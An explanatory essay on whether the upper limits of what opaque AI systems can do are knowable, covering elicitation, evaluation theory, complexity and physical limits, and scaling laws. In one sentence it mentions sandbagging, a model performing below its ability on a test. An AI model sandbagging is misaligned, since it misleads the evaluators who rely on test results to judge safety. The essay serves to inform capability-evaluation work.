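# Whether capability ceilings can be known for AI systems whose internal mechanisms are not understood

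## What would it mean to know the most an AI system can do?

A capability ceiling is the most that an AI system can do on a task under stated conditions, such as how much computing power it may use and what changes people may make to it. Developers who want to show that a system is safe to release often argue that it cannot do some harmful thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. That argument is only as sound as the evidence that the system cannot do it. A lower bound on the ceiling is a level that the system has been shown to reach, and an upper bound is a level that it has been shown not to exceed. Knowing the ceiling exactly would mean showing that the two bounds are equal.

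Engineers can use a bridge's drawings to calculate the most weight it can carry. Nobody can yet calculate the most a modern AI model can do from what is inside it. People can inspect every number in the model, but they do not understand its inner process well enough to explain or predict its abilities, which makes it an opaque system. This opacity comes from how developers make these models.

### Training, post-training and scaffolds

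The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of developing a model. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and the strengths of the connections between units are numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. A language model is usually trained to predict the next word, and when a prediction is off, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Researchers measure the effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) required. The result is called a base model. It develops abilities such as translating Polish or differentiating a function because they improve its predictions, not because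 a programmer wrote rules for them.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the base model on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters or, in mathematics and programming, automatic checks judge the outputs. Developers then build a scaffold around the model, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Many recent models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. This uses test-time compute, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

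The same weights can be used in very different systems, such as a chat window that allows a thousand tokens or a scaffold that runs for a week with a proof checker attached. According to the same report, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, and less from size alone. A ceiling measured in the chat window may therefore reveal little about what the model can do in the scaffold.

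A model's weights are stored in a file, which some developers let anyone download. Whoever has the file can copy it, read any number in it and alter it, but it contains no explanation of how the model works. What a model has learned is spread across many units, so it is hard to isolate the part responsible for any one behaviour, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The methods that try to do so rest on major simplifying assumptions. People therefore learn what a model can do mostly by setting it tasks.

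### Why success and failure count differently

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. The proof showed conclusively that Claude could prove the hypothesis with Alpöge's help. But if it had not yet been found, no observation could have shown that they were unable to find it. Even a hundred failed attempts would have shown only that Claude failed with the prompts and budgets used in those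 attempts.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success conclusively establishes a lower bound on capability, while a failure does not on its own give strong evidence that the ability is missing. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have done enough elicitation, which means any effort to get a model to show its best performance, by prompting, tools, more computing or further training. For example, one new scaffold raised the same model's score on a set of software-exploitation tasks from 5% to 71%. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats the point as common knowledge and adds that a claim that a model cannot do something is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

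Failures also have more ordinary causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists an unlucky run of the model, an ambiguous question and a marking program that misreads the answer, and concludes that a single failed item does not identify the cause of the failure. A model may also perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

Successes also need careful interpretation. A right answer on a multiple-choice exam can come from a guess or from a copy of the exam in the training data, in which case it shows only an ability to guess or recite. Scores can also change when a different judge grades the same answers. A theorem proved in Lean is about the cleanest case, because the checker accepts only valid proofs and a valid proof is the goal.

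### What "can" means

A pianist who is asleep can still play the piano, because "can" describes what would happen under suitable conditions. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to AI, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts their definition: a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Trying, in this sense, doesn't require a wish or intention. An output counts as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at that task. A rough behavioural test for addition is whether the answer changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the problem is reworded. A model instructed to reply "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right but fail this test, so its correct answer is not evidence that it can add. A refusal isn't an attempt either, so it is not evidence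 that the model can't add.

Written out, the account runs as follows. A model can do X if there exist some background conditions B (a prompt, sampling settings, a set of tools) such that, across a suitable range of tasks,

P(success | attempt, B) ≥ r,

where r is the reliability that the evaluator demands. The asymmetry between success and failure now falls straight out of the logic. To show that the model can, a tester needs one B that works. To show that it cannot, the tester must rule out every B, and there are more prompts and scaffolds than anyone will ever try.

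Two parts of the formula cause problems. The first is r, the reliability requirement. Without it the account would be uninformative, because even a program that picks tokens at random has a tiny chance of producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds to address this. For a given computing budget, a task counts as impossible for the model if its success probability is below a tiny ε, and as reliably solvable if it is above a feasibility level δ. Tasks in between form the frontier. The right thresholds depend on the use. A 1% chance of success is useless in a surgeon but ample in a theorem prover, because a checker can discard the failed attempts.

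The other is B, which must not contain the answer. A model given the whole proof in its prompt is copying, but the case is less clear if the prompt includes three helpful lemmas. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) makes the effect of such help measurable by defining a model's capability on a task separately for when the tester supplies none of the intermediate results the task depends on, when the tester supplies correct ones, and when the tester supplies wrong ones. A model therefore gets three figures for each task, and an evaluator who reports a ceiling has to say which one it is.

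### Four ceilings

The meaning of a capability ceiling depends on the conditions the evaluator allows. People who disagree about whether a limit exists often mean different limits, and at least four need separate names.

The test-budget ceiling is the most that a particular model achieves with a fixed prompt, scaffold, number of tokens and number of attempts. Suppose testers give a model the bare statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a proof checker, ten million tokens and twenty attempts. With enough repetitions, they can accurately measure how well the model does under those conditions. That measurement no longer applies if somebody doubles the number of tokens.

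The elicitation ceiling is the most that anyone could get from the same model by any means, including further training and human guidance. In Alpöge's account, as relayed in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began in an easier mathematical setting and steered the work towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas, while Claude came up with a crucial step near the end. The proof is therefore a lower bound on what the model and an expert can do together. It doesn't show whether the same weights could produce the proof without a mathematician, and twenty failed attempts without him wouldn't settle that either.

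A usable elicitation ceiling states how much "further training" it allows, and on what data. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which a model acquires only through explicit training. If the ceiling included unlimited training, this distinction would disappear, and none of the original model would have to remain, because a developer could overwrite every weight in it. A developer could also fine-tune a model on a published proof until it recited the text. The model would then succeed at producing the proof, but that would not be evidence of mathematical ability.

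The training-compute ceiling covers every model that anyone could train with a given number of operations. The claim "No model with 10^25 operations of training can prove the Riemann hypothesis" applies to all training recipes, including those nobody has thought of yet. Barnett and Thiergart observe that better algorithms can yield more capable models from the same compute, so even knowing one model's elicitation ceiling exactly would not establish the training-compute ceiling. A claim about what present-day recipes achieve with that compute is narrower and easier to support, but it needs a date because recipes can improve.

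The method ceiling applies to a whole way of building AI, at any scale. One example is the claim that networks trained to predict text, however large, can never prove a theorem that calls for a new idea. A plainer version of the claim, that they can never contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is now false. The version about new ideas is harder to judge. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that a proof of the hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. But Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that mathematicians cannot yet tell what new ideas it contains.

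Lower bounds carry over from narrower ceilings to wider ones, and upper bounds from wider to narrower. If a model proves a theorem within a small test budget, then with that budget and the same help, the theorem is also within reach of the model under better elicitation, of the best model at that training compute, and of the method. An upper bound on the method, if anyone had one, would apply to every model built that way. But a failure within a small test budget implies nothing about the wider ceilings. Barnett and Thiergart's thesis that tests cannot establish upper bounds is right about the elicitation ceiling and everything wider. It is too strong for the test-budget ceiling, and they partly concede this when they allow statistical predictions about tasks from the same set. They also identify a useful middle case, the risk that people misuse a model, where evaluators need to be better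 at elicitation only than the likely attackers, which is a hard but finite task.

### From a score to an ability

Even the test-budget ceiling cannot be read directly from test scores. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a benchmark score is an inference that presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable. Most evaluations are implicitly based on classical test theory, the oldest theory in psychometrics. It takes the observed score φ to be a true score θ plus random error, φ = θ + ε. The errors average out to zero, so capability is just average performance. Item response theory treats θ as a hidden trait. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer to question i is σ(aθ − b), where b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Other theories break ability into separate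 skills and allow for slips and lucky guesses.

To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on many rewordings of eight language and reasoning tasks and analysed the same answers under four theories. The first two theories mostly ranked the models alike, but one model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on one of them because that task's questions were easier. The two skill-based theories disagreed about social reasoning. One produced markedly higher scores because it allowed for wrong answers caused by missing world knowledge rather than poor social reasoning.

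Jo and Wilson's remarks on error are the most relevant to ceilings. Human slips are roughly random, whereas a model's performance shifts systematically with the wording of the question, the sampling settings and the preceding context. Jo and Wilson add a term for each of these shifts, and in their experiment they average over many wordings on the assumption that the shifts cancel. This is sensible for estimating typical performance, but a ceiling depends on the most favourable wording, and an average understates it by the size of the most favourable shift. They propose an Evaluation Card on which testers declare, among other things, which factors they averaged over and which they held fixed. Their own experiment held the mode of use fixed, with no extended reasoning and no choosing of the best among several samples, so its results apply to a fairly small test budget.

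### Proofs, statistical bounds and working bounds

An upper bound can have one of three levels of support. The strongest is a proof, a deduction from stated premises. For example, a system limited to one million output tokens cannot write out Alpöge's proof in full, because the proof is 17 million lines of code. This bound is certain, and establishing it doesn't require looking inside the model, but it is narrow because a shorter proof may exist. Mathematicians are still working through a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

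Repeated failures at a task can put an upper limit on a model's chance of success, at a stated level of confidence. If a model's chance of success per attempt is p, the probability that it fails n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n at 95% confidence, so a hundred failures put p below roughly 3%. But a model with p = 1% will fail a hundred times in a row in 37% of such tests, and in a thousand attempts it will almost certainly succeed at least once, which is enough to prove a theorem. The bound also holds only for the conditions under which the model was tested. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of the questions from a standard cybersecurity set, testers can expect about the same on further questions from that set, but real tasks do not come from a standard set.

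A working bound is a practical judgement about the most a system can do, reached by testing hard, adding a safety margin, and setting a date or event after which the claim lapses. Safety frameworks at AI companies have relied on something like this. Each round of tests justifies some further development, but confidence in the results fades as development continues, and the next round is supposed to come before that confidence runs out. The margin is the presumed gap between abilities that serve as a warning and abilities that are dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can guarantee this gap. A system may cross it between tests, the warning abilities and the dangerous ones may appear together, and a better elicitation method may raise both at once. These are serious objections to any particular margin, but they are weaker against a bound with cancellation conditions set in advance,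 since a new elicitation method can be one of those conditions.

A bound on what AI can do can quickly go out of date. Superforecasters, people with strong records in prediction, had given a 10% chance that another of the Millennium problems, famous prize problems that include the Riemann hypothesis, would be solved by the end of 2026. One miss does not discredit a 10% forecast, but anyone using it as a working bound would have had to withdraw that bound on 20 November. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed mathematics problems that require "novel insight or heavy compositional reasoning" among the tasks that most experts agreed AI could not perform. That list described the systems current in February, which were no longer the current ones by November.

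## Can mathematics or physics set a limit without looking inside the system?

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used a wrong theory of heat to derive an upper limit on what any heat engine can do. He thought heat was a fluid, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. An engine got work from caloric as it fell from a hot body to a cold one, much as a mill gets work from falling water. The best conceivable engine would be reversible, meaning that running it backwards would take the same amount of work to lift the same caloric back. If someone built a better engine between the same two temperatures, part of its work could drive the reversible engine backwards and return all the caloric to the hot body, leaving a surplus of work. This would be perpetual motion, which Carnot took to be impossible. So no engine can outdo a reversible one, and since the argument does not depend on steam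 or pistons, the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

By 1851 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had given up the caloric theory, because an engine uses up some of its heat in doing work. They rebuilt Carnot's argument on a different premise, that heat doesn't pass from cold to hot by itself, and reached the same conclusion. In modern terms, an engine can turn at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, where both temperatures are measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 450 kelvin and a condenser at 300 kelvin, the limit is a third. The engines of Carnot's day managed a few per cent.

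We can therefore know a ceiling without knowing the mechanism. Carnot needed a premise that held for every engine and a quantity that anyone could measure from outside. The same combination would give a proof about an opaque AI system. But Carnot's limit on efficiency was about a third, while engines in 1824 achieved only a few per cent, so a mine owner could have learned very little from the correct limit about how next year's engine would perform.

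### What fits into a single pass

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. A transformer processes its input tokens in parallel, passing them through a fixed number of layers, often several dozen. A longer input gives each layer more work but doesn't add layers. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can do in a single pass, without written reasoning. Any problem it can solve that way belongs to a class known as TC0.

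TC0 is the class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. The circuit's gates output 0 or 1, and they include AND, OR, NOT and a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and the depth, which is the number of gates a signal passes through one after another, may not grow with the input. Such circuits can add, multiply and sort, but they cannot carry out a chain of steps that gets longer as the input does. Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, an assumption that real models easily satisfy.

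The limit holds for every possible setting of the weights, so neither prompting nor fine-tuning can get around it. Testing cannot establish a limit that general. But it is hard to determine which tasks the limit excludes.

Suppose someone shuffles five cups, A B C D E, by following a list of instructions, and the task is to work out their final order. The first instruction is to swap the first two cups, which gives B A C D E. The second is to move the last cup to the front, which gives E B A C D. The third is to reverse the middle three, which gives E C A B D. The order of the instructions matters, since reversing the first two would have given A E B C D after two steps. If every instruction rotated the row, order wouldn't matter, and one could add up the rotations, which a shallow circuit does well. Nobody knows a similar shortcut for arbitrary shuffles of five things. The best known parallel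 method is to merge neighbouring instructions into single shuffles, then merge those in the same way until one is left. A thousand instructions take ten rounds of merging and a million take twenty, so the number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers in a network is fixed.

In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this task is as hard as any in another class, NC1, where the depth of the circuit may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. A single transformer pass is certain to stay within TC0, so if TC0 is smaller than NC1, no transformer can track the cups in one pass for lists of every length. Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 is smaller but have no proof, so this limit is only probable. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a selection of results that an unreleased OpenAI model had produced by 7 October 2026, has 40 entries in theoretical computer science, but none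 of their titles mentions such a proof. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how many additions and multiplications certain polynomials need. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls it the field's most important result of the year so far, but adds that it doesn't supply a technique for separating the traditional classes.

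A proof of the separation would have limited practical effect, because the limit concerns lists of *every* length. If each round of merging takes two layers, a model with eighty layers could manage forty rounds, enough for 2^40 instructions, or about a trillion. That is far more than anyone will enter. The theorem does not rule out weights that would do this, though training might never find them.

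Written reasoning removes even this obstacle. A model that can write down the row after each shuffle only has to make one easy move at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that if the number of written steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way. P includes sorting, route-finding, linear programming and most other algorithms in daily use. Tests are needed to measure how much models gain from longer reasoning in practice, but the narrow limit applied to models used without written reasoning, and developers stopped using models only in that way some time ago.

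### How much the weights can hold

A file of n bits can be in only 2^n different states, so it cannot hold more than n bits of information. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so no training method can get more than that amount of facts into it. That limit is certain, though experiments suggest that models stay well below it.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented biographies so that they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared a hundred times. In 2025 Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which can only be memorised, and enlarged the dataset until the amount the models retained levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing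 each parameter at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the figure only from about 3.5 to 3.8, so file size is not what limits memorisation.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. A random ten-digit telephone number contains about 33 bits, so the model could memorise about 7.6 billion of them. The 31-gigabyte figure is less secure than the 140-gigabyte one because it rests on a pattern observed in one family of models, trained in the usual way. A different design might store more in each parameter.

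We can infer little about ability from either figure. If the model has a search tool, the telephone directory can be stored elsewhere, and the weights need to hold only the ability to look things up. A model that can reason can also work out facts instead of storing them. No disk on Earth could store the products of all the pairs of ten-digit numbers, of which there are about 10^20, but the method for multiplying them fits on a page. Storage limits how many facts a model can know that do not follow from other facts, but a model that can derive things needs far fewer of these.

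### Questions that no program can always answer

Some tasks are beyond every program, whatever its size. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, we could use it to build a contrary program. This program would take in the text of any program, use the checker to predict what that program does when fed its own text, and then do the opposite, running forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs forever". When the contrary program is fed its own text, whatever verdict the checker gives is wrong, so no such checker can exist. Like Carnot's limit on engines, this result does not depend on inner workings, so it holds for neural networks and for anything that replaces them.

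In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs. His theorem covers, for example, the question of whether a program will ever output a working cyberattack. It therefore limits evaluators as well as AI systems. Nobody can write a general procedure that correctly certifies, for every AI program, what it will never do.

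Turing and Rice rule out a procedure that works for *all* programs, but some individual programs can still be certified. Anyone can see that a program which prints "hello" and ends will stop. A far harder case was settled in November. It concerns a program that goes through the whole numbers one by one, tests an inequality about the sum of each number's divisors, and stops if the inequality ever fails. The program is easy to write, but for decades nobody could say whether it stops, because the inequality fails for some number exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. The proof by Alpöge and Claude shows that it never stops.

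Rice's theorem is also less relevant to AI models than people sometimes suppose, because it concerns programs with unlimited memory, while a model with fixed weights and bounded input and output is finite. An evaluator could in principle run such a model on every possible prompt, though this is infeasible in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 prompts of a thousand tokens. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that may sometimes answer "don't know", and researchers have used such checkers to prove properties of particular trained networks.

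### A limit that fell in October

Some problems can be solved in principle, but only with an enormous amount of computing time or memory. Limits based on this difficulty seem more useful than limits based on impossibility, since every real system has finite resources. However, most of them rest on unproven assumptions.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one such assumption. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 12 is on". The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2^n steps. In August 2026, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the record, listed the best known method as taking about 1.307^n steps. For a hundred switches, that is around 4 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan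 Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a limit to such progress: for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. If they are right, people might get the 1.307 down to 1.1 or 1.01, but not arbitrarily close to 1.

In October 2026, AI models at two companies found algorithms that do get arbitrarily close. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is 2 to a power of the order of n log log n / √log n. That power divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes another refutation. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October, in 14 million output tokens and with no human input. The storage limit did not prevent this,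 because no such algorithm existed for the model to memorise.

Researchers had derived many other limits from this hypothesis and from a stronger version that was refuted with it. Fortnow gives three examples. The first is that finding the largest clique (a group whose members are all connected to one another) in a network of n people takes time exponential in n. The second is that, for a clique of a given size k, no method is much faster than trying every group of k. The third, derived from the stronger version, is that finding two perpendicular vectors in a collection of n takes time close to n². All three have lost their support, but Fortnow points out that they may still be true, because refuting a premise doesn't refute what people inferred from it. The new algorithm also doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT produces too many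 switches.

Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-author on the blog, reviewed the grounds for several conjectures like this hypothesis in a two-year-old draft, published as Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The first ground for each is that many people have looked for a fast algorithm and not found one, which he says is "not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting". For P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve, he gives a better reason, which is that a fast algorithm for one hard problem would yield fast algorithms for thousands of others. Two of the lesser conjectures have no comparable support, so, as with a model's failed test, the attempts may simply not have been good enough. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow had granted that the strong version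 of the hypothesis might be false but thought that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon. A month after the AI refutations, Cook (2026) pointed to a simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

None of this makes a real puzzle any easier. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the refutation's own parameters that the algorithm simply tries every setting on any input with fewer than 2^131071 switches and demands. By comparison, the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Engineers routinely solve industrial puzzles with millions of switches by other methods, and did so before the claimed refutation. These limits describe how the time needed for the worst cases grows as the input grows without end, so whether such an assumption is true doesn't determine whether the cases people care about are easy or hard.

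The same goes for P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in it from 97% to 95% after the October refutations, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any possible set of weights, fails on some problem such as finding cliques. This would set an upper limit on AI, but he also notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with neural networks that work fine on the problems people care about.

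### How far the certain limits are from the useful ones

Mathematics can sometimes set a limit as exact as the one Carnot set for heat engines. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n to the power 9/4. An OpenAI model found a method that fast in October, and the proof that no method is faster followed in November. The upper and lower bounds meet, so this ceiling is known exactly, and no future AI will beat it. But it is a ceiling on one task, and it doesn't show what any particular model can do with the result of the multiplication.

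Chess shows how wide the gap can be between proven limits and practical ability. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play in chess, extended to boards of any size, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. Their proof relies on no unproved assumption, so a transformer limited to polynomially many reasoning steps certainly cannot play perfectly on every board. But on the ordinary board, chess programs have beaten the best humans for decades without playing perfectly. The theorem would not have helped anyone in 1990 predict whether a machine would defeat the world champion.

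Most questions that matter for safety, like the one about the champion, are about whether a system can do something that skilled people already do, such as break into a network or plan a series of laboratory experiments. People do these things even though they cannot decide every halting problem or play perfect chess on enormous boards either. A limit that also applies to human experts therefore cannot show that a machine is unable to match them. Limits specific to AI models, on what they can compute in a single pass and how much their weights can store, could in principle show this, but they no longer constrain the system once it is allowed to reason in writing or use a search tool.

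Some limits are useful when the task depends on information the system cannot get. If someone picks a 128-bit key at random and the model receives no clue to it, the model's chance of naming the key in one guess is 1 in 2^128, however intelligent it is. This upper bound is tight, and deriving it requires no knowledge of the model's weights. It applies only while the model has to guess, and a capable system might find a copy of the key in a log file or persuade the key's owner to reveal it.

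The last limit comes from physics and is the one most like Carnot's. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. A data centre that draws a gigawatt for a year could therefore erase at most about 10^37 bits. If each arithmetic operation erases a thousand bits, the data centre could perform 10^34 operations, ten million times as many as a training run of 10^27. A computer that avoided erasing bits could perform even more. Turning a limit on operations into a limit on ability would also require knowing how much ability each operation adds.

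## How well does training compute predict what a model will be able to do?

In 2022 the AI company DeepMind trained a language model, Chinchilla, with about as many operations as it had used for an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% of the questions correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%. The number of training operations therefore doesn't determine the score by itself, even for two models from the same company.

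Researchers usually estimate how much ability extra compute adds by first relating compute to loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and then relating loss to success at tasks.

### From compute to loss

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on the token that does come next is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text.

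Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, to find out how the average falls as models and datasets grow. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) they fitted the results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term A/N^α is the penalty for the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for its limited training. Both penalties shrink towards zero as N and D grow, so the loss approaches E, the floor. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

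Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

Researchers often quote perplexity, e^L, instead of L. Chinchilla's perplexity is about 7, which means its next-token predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, or about 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. The loss formula gives a higher loss, about 1.99, for Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Developers could thus get a lower loss from the same compute by training a smaller model on more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as twenty tokens per parameter, but notes that many developers deliberately use far more because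 a small model is cheaper to run. Calculating a model's loss from its compute therefore also requires knowing how the developer divided that compute between model size and training text.

The floor is not known precisely to two decimal places. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, fitted the formula again, and got a floor of about 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. One of the original authors later confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The same fault had produced a range for one derived exponent so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*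 (2026) repeated the check on the published graph and got a range more than forty times as wide as DeepMind's.

The correction hardly matters for Chinchilla itself, since the refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94. It matters more for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training tokens, which would take a hundred times the compute. The 2022 values predict a loss of 1.81 for that model. This is just below the refitted floor, so if Besiroglu and colleagues are right, no model that follows the formula could reach it, whatever its size.

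More careful fitting reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and fitted the formula to each by the standard method. They then searched for other values of the five constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run's compute. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in the mildest case and 146 in the worst. Some of this spread comes from the standard method's failure to find the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, where they could prove that two fits were both within 1% of the best possible, the compute estimates still differed by a factor of 75.

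The formula predicts much better when the larger model is not far beyond the models it was fitted to. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained thousands of models with between 4 million and 268 million parameters, and found that a law fitted to the smaller ones predicted the loss of models about ten times as large. They had to tune the training settings thoroughly to get this result. They couldn't fit a reliable law with 16 combinations of settings at each size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. Curves fitted to separate samples of runs agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied widely. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions also got worse in DeepMind's own data as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the predicted ones widened. The formula is therefore more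 reliable for a developer planning a run ten times as large as the last one than for somebody who wants to know where progress ends.

### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on ability

Even if the floor were known exactly, it would not be a limit on what models can do, because it measures how unpredictable text is. Nobody can know which name follows "My eldest cousin is called". A perfect predictor would give each name the right probability and still have a loss well above zero on that token. Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that remains for an ideal predictor.

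An ideal predictor in this sense has no limit on its size or computing time. If a web page prints a very long number followed by its two prime factors, the factors add almost nothing to the page's entropy, because the number determines them. An ideal predictor would get them right even if finding them took an enormous calculation. It would also predict the next line of a correct proof, or a grandmaster's next move, as well as the preceding text allows. A model at the true floor would be far more capable than any person at many tasks, so the floor rules out few of the capabilities that people worry about.

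Rare skills also barely affect a model's average loss. In a dataset of a trillion tokens, a million might depend on some unusual ability, such as spotting the flaw in a piece of security software. If a model acquires that ability and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1, its average loss falls by about 0.000005. The standard error in the refitted floor is about six thousand times as large, so a model could have or lack the ability with no visible effect on the scaling curve.

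The formula also describes base models, which people rarely use without further training. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for a correct proof regardless of its wording, and may make the model worse at predicting ordinary web pages. The formula omits test-time compute, which developers can substitute for some training compute.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but in 2022 many researchers were struck by how abruptly some test scores rose. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted it. Versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply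 at around 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

One of their examples is a proposed ceiling on a method that turned out to be wrong. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, shown a single example first, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its design or its training to predict the next token, and proposed building a model that reads in both directions. Chinchilla, trained with about 5 × 10^23 operations, also failed. Google's PaLM, which like GPT-3 reads only from left to right, beat chance with 2.5 × 10^24 operations, so about five times as much compute was enough without the proposed redesign.

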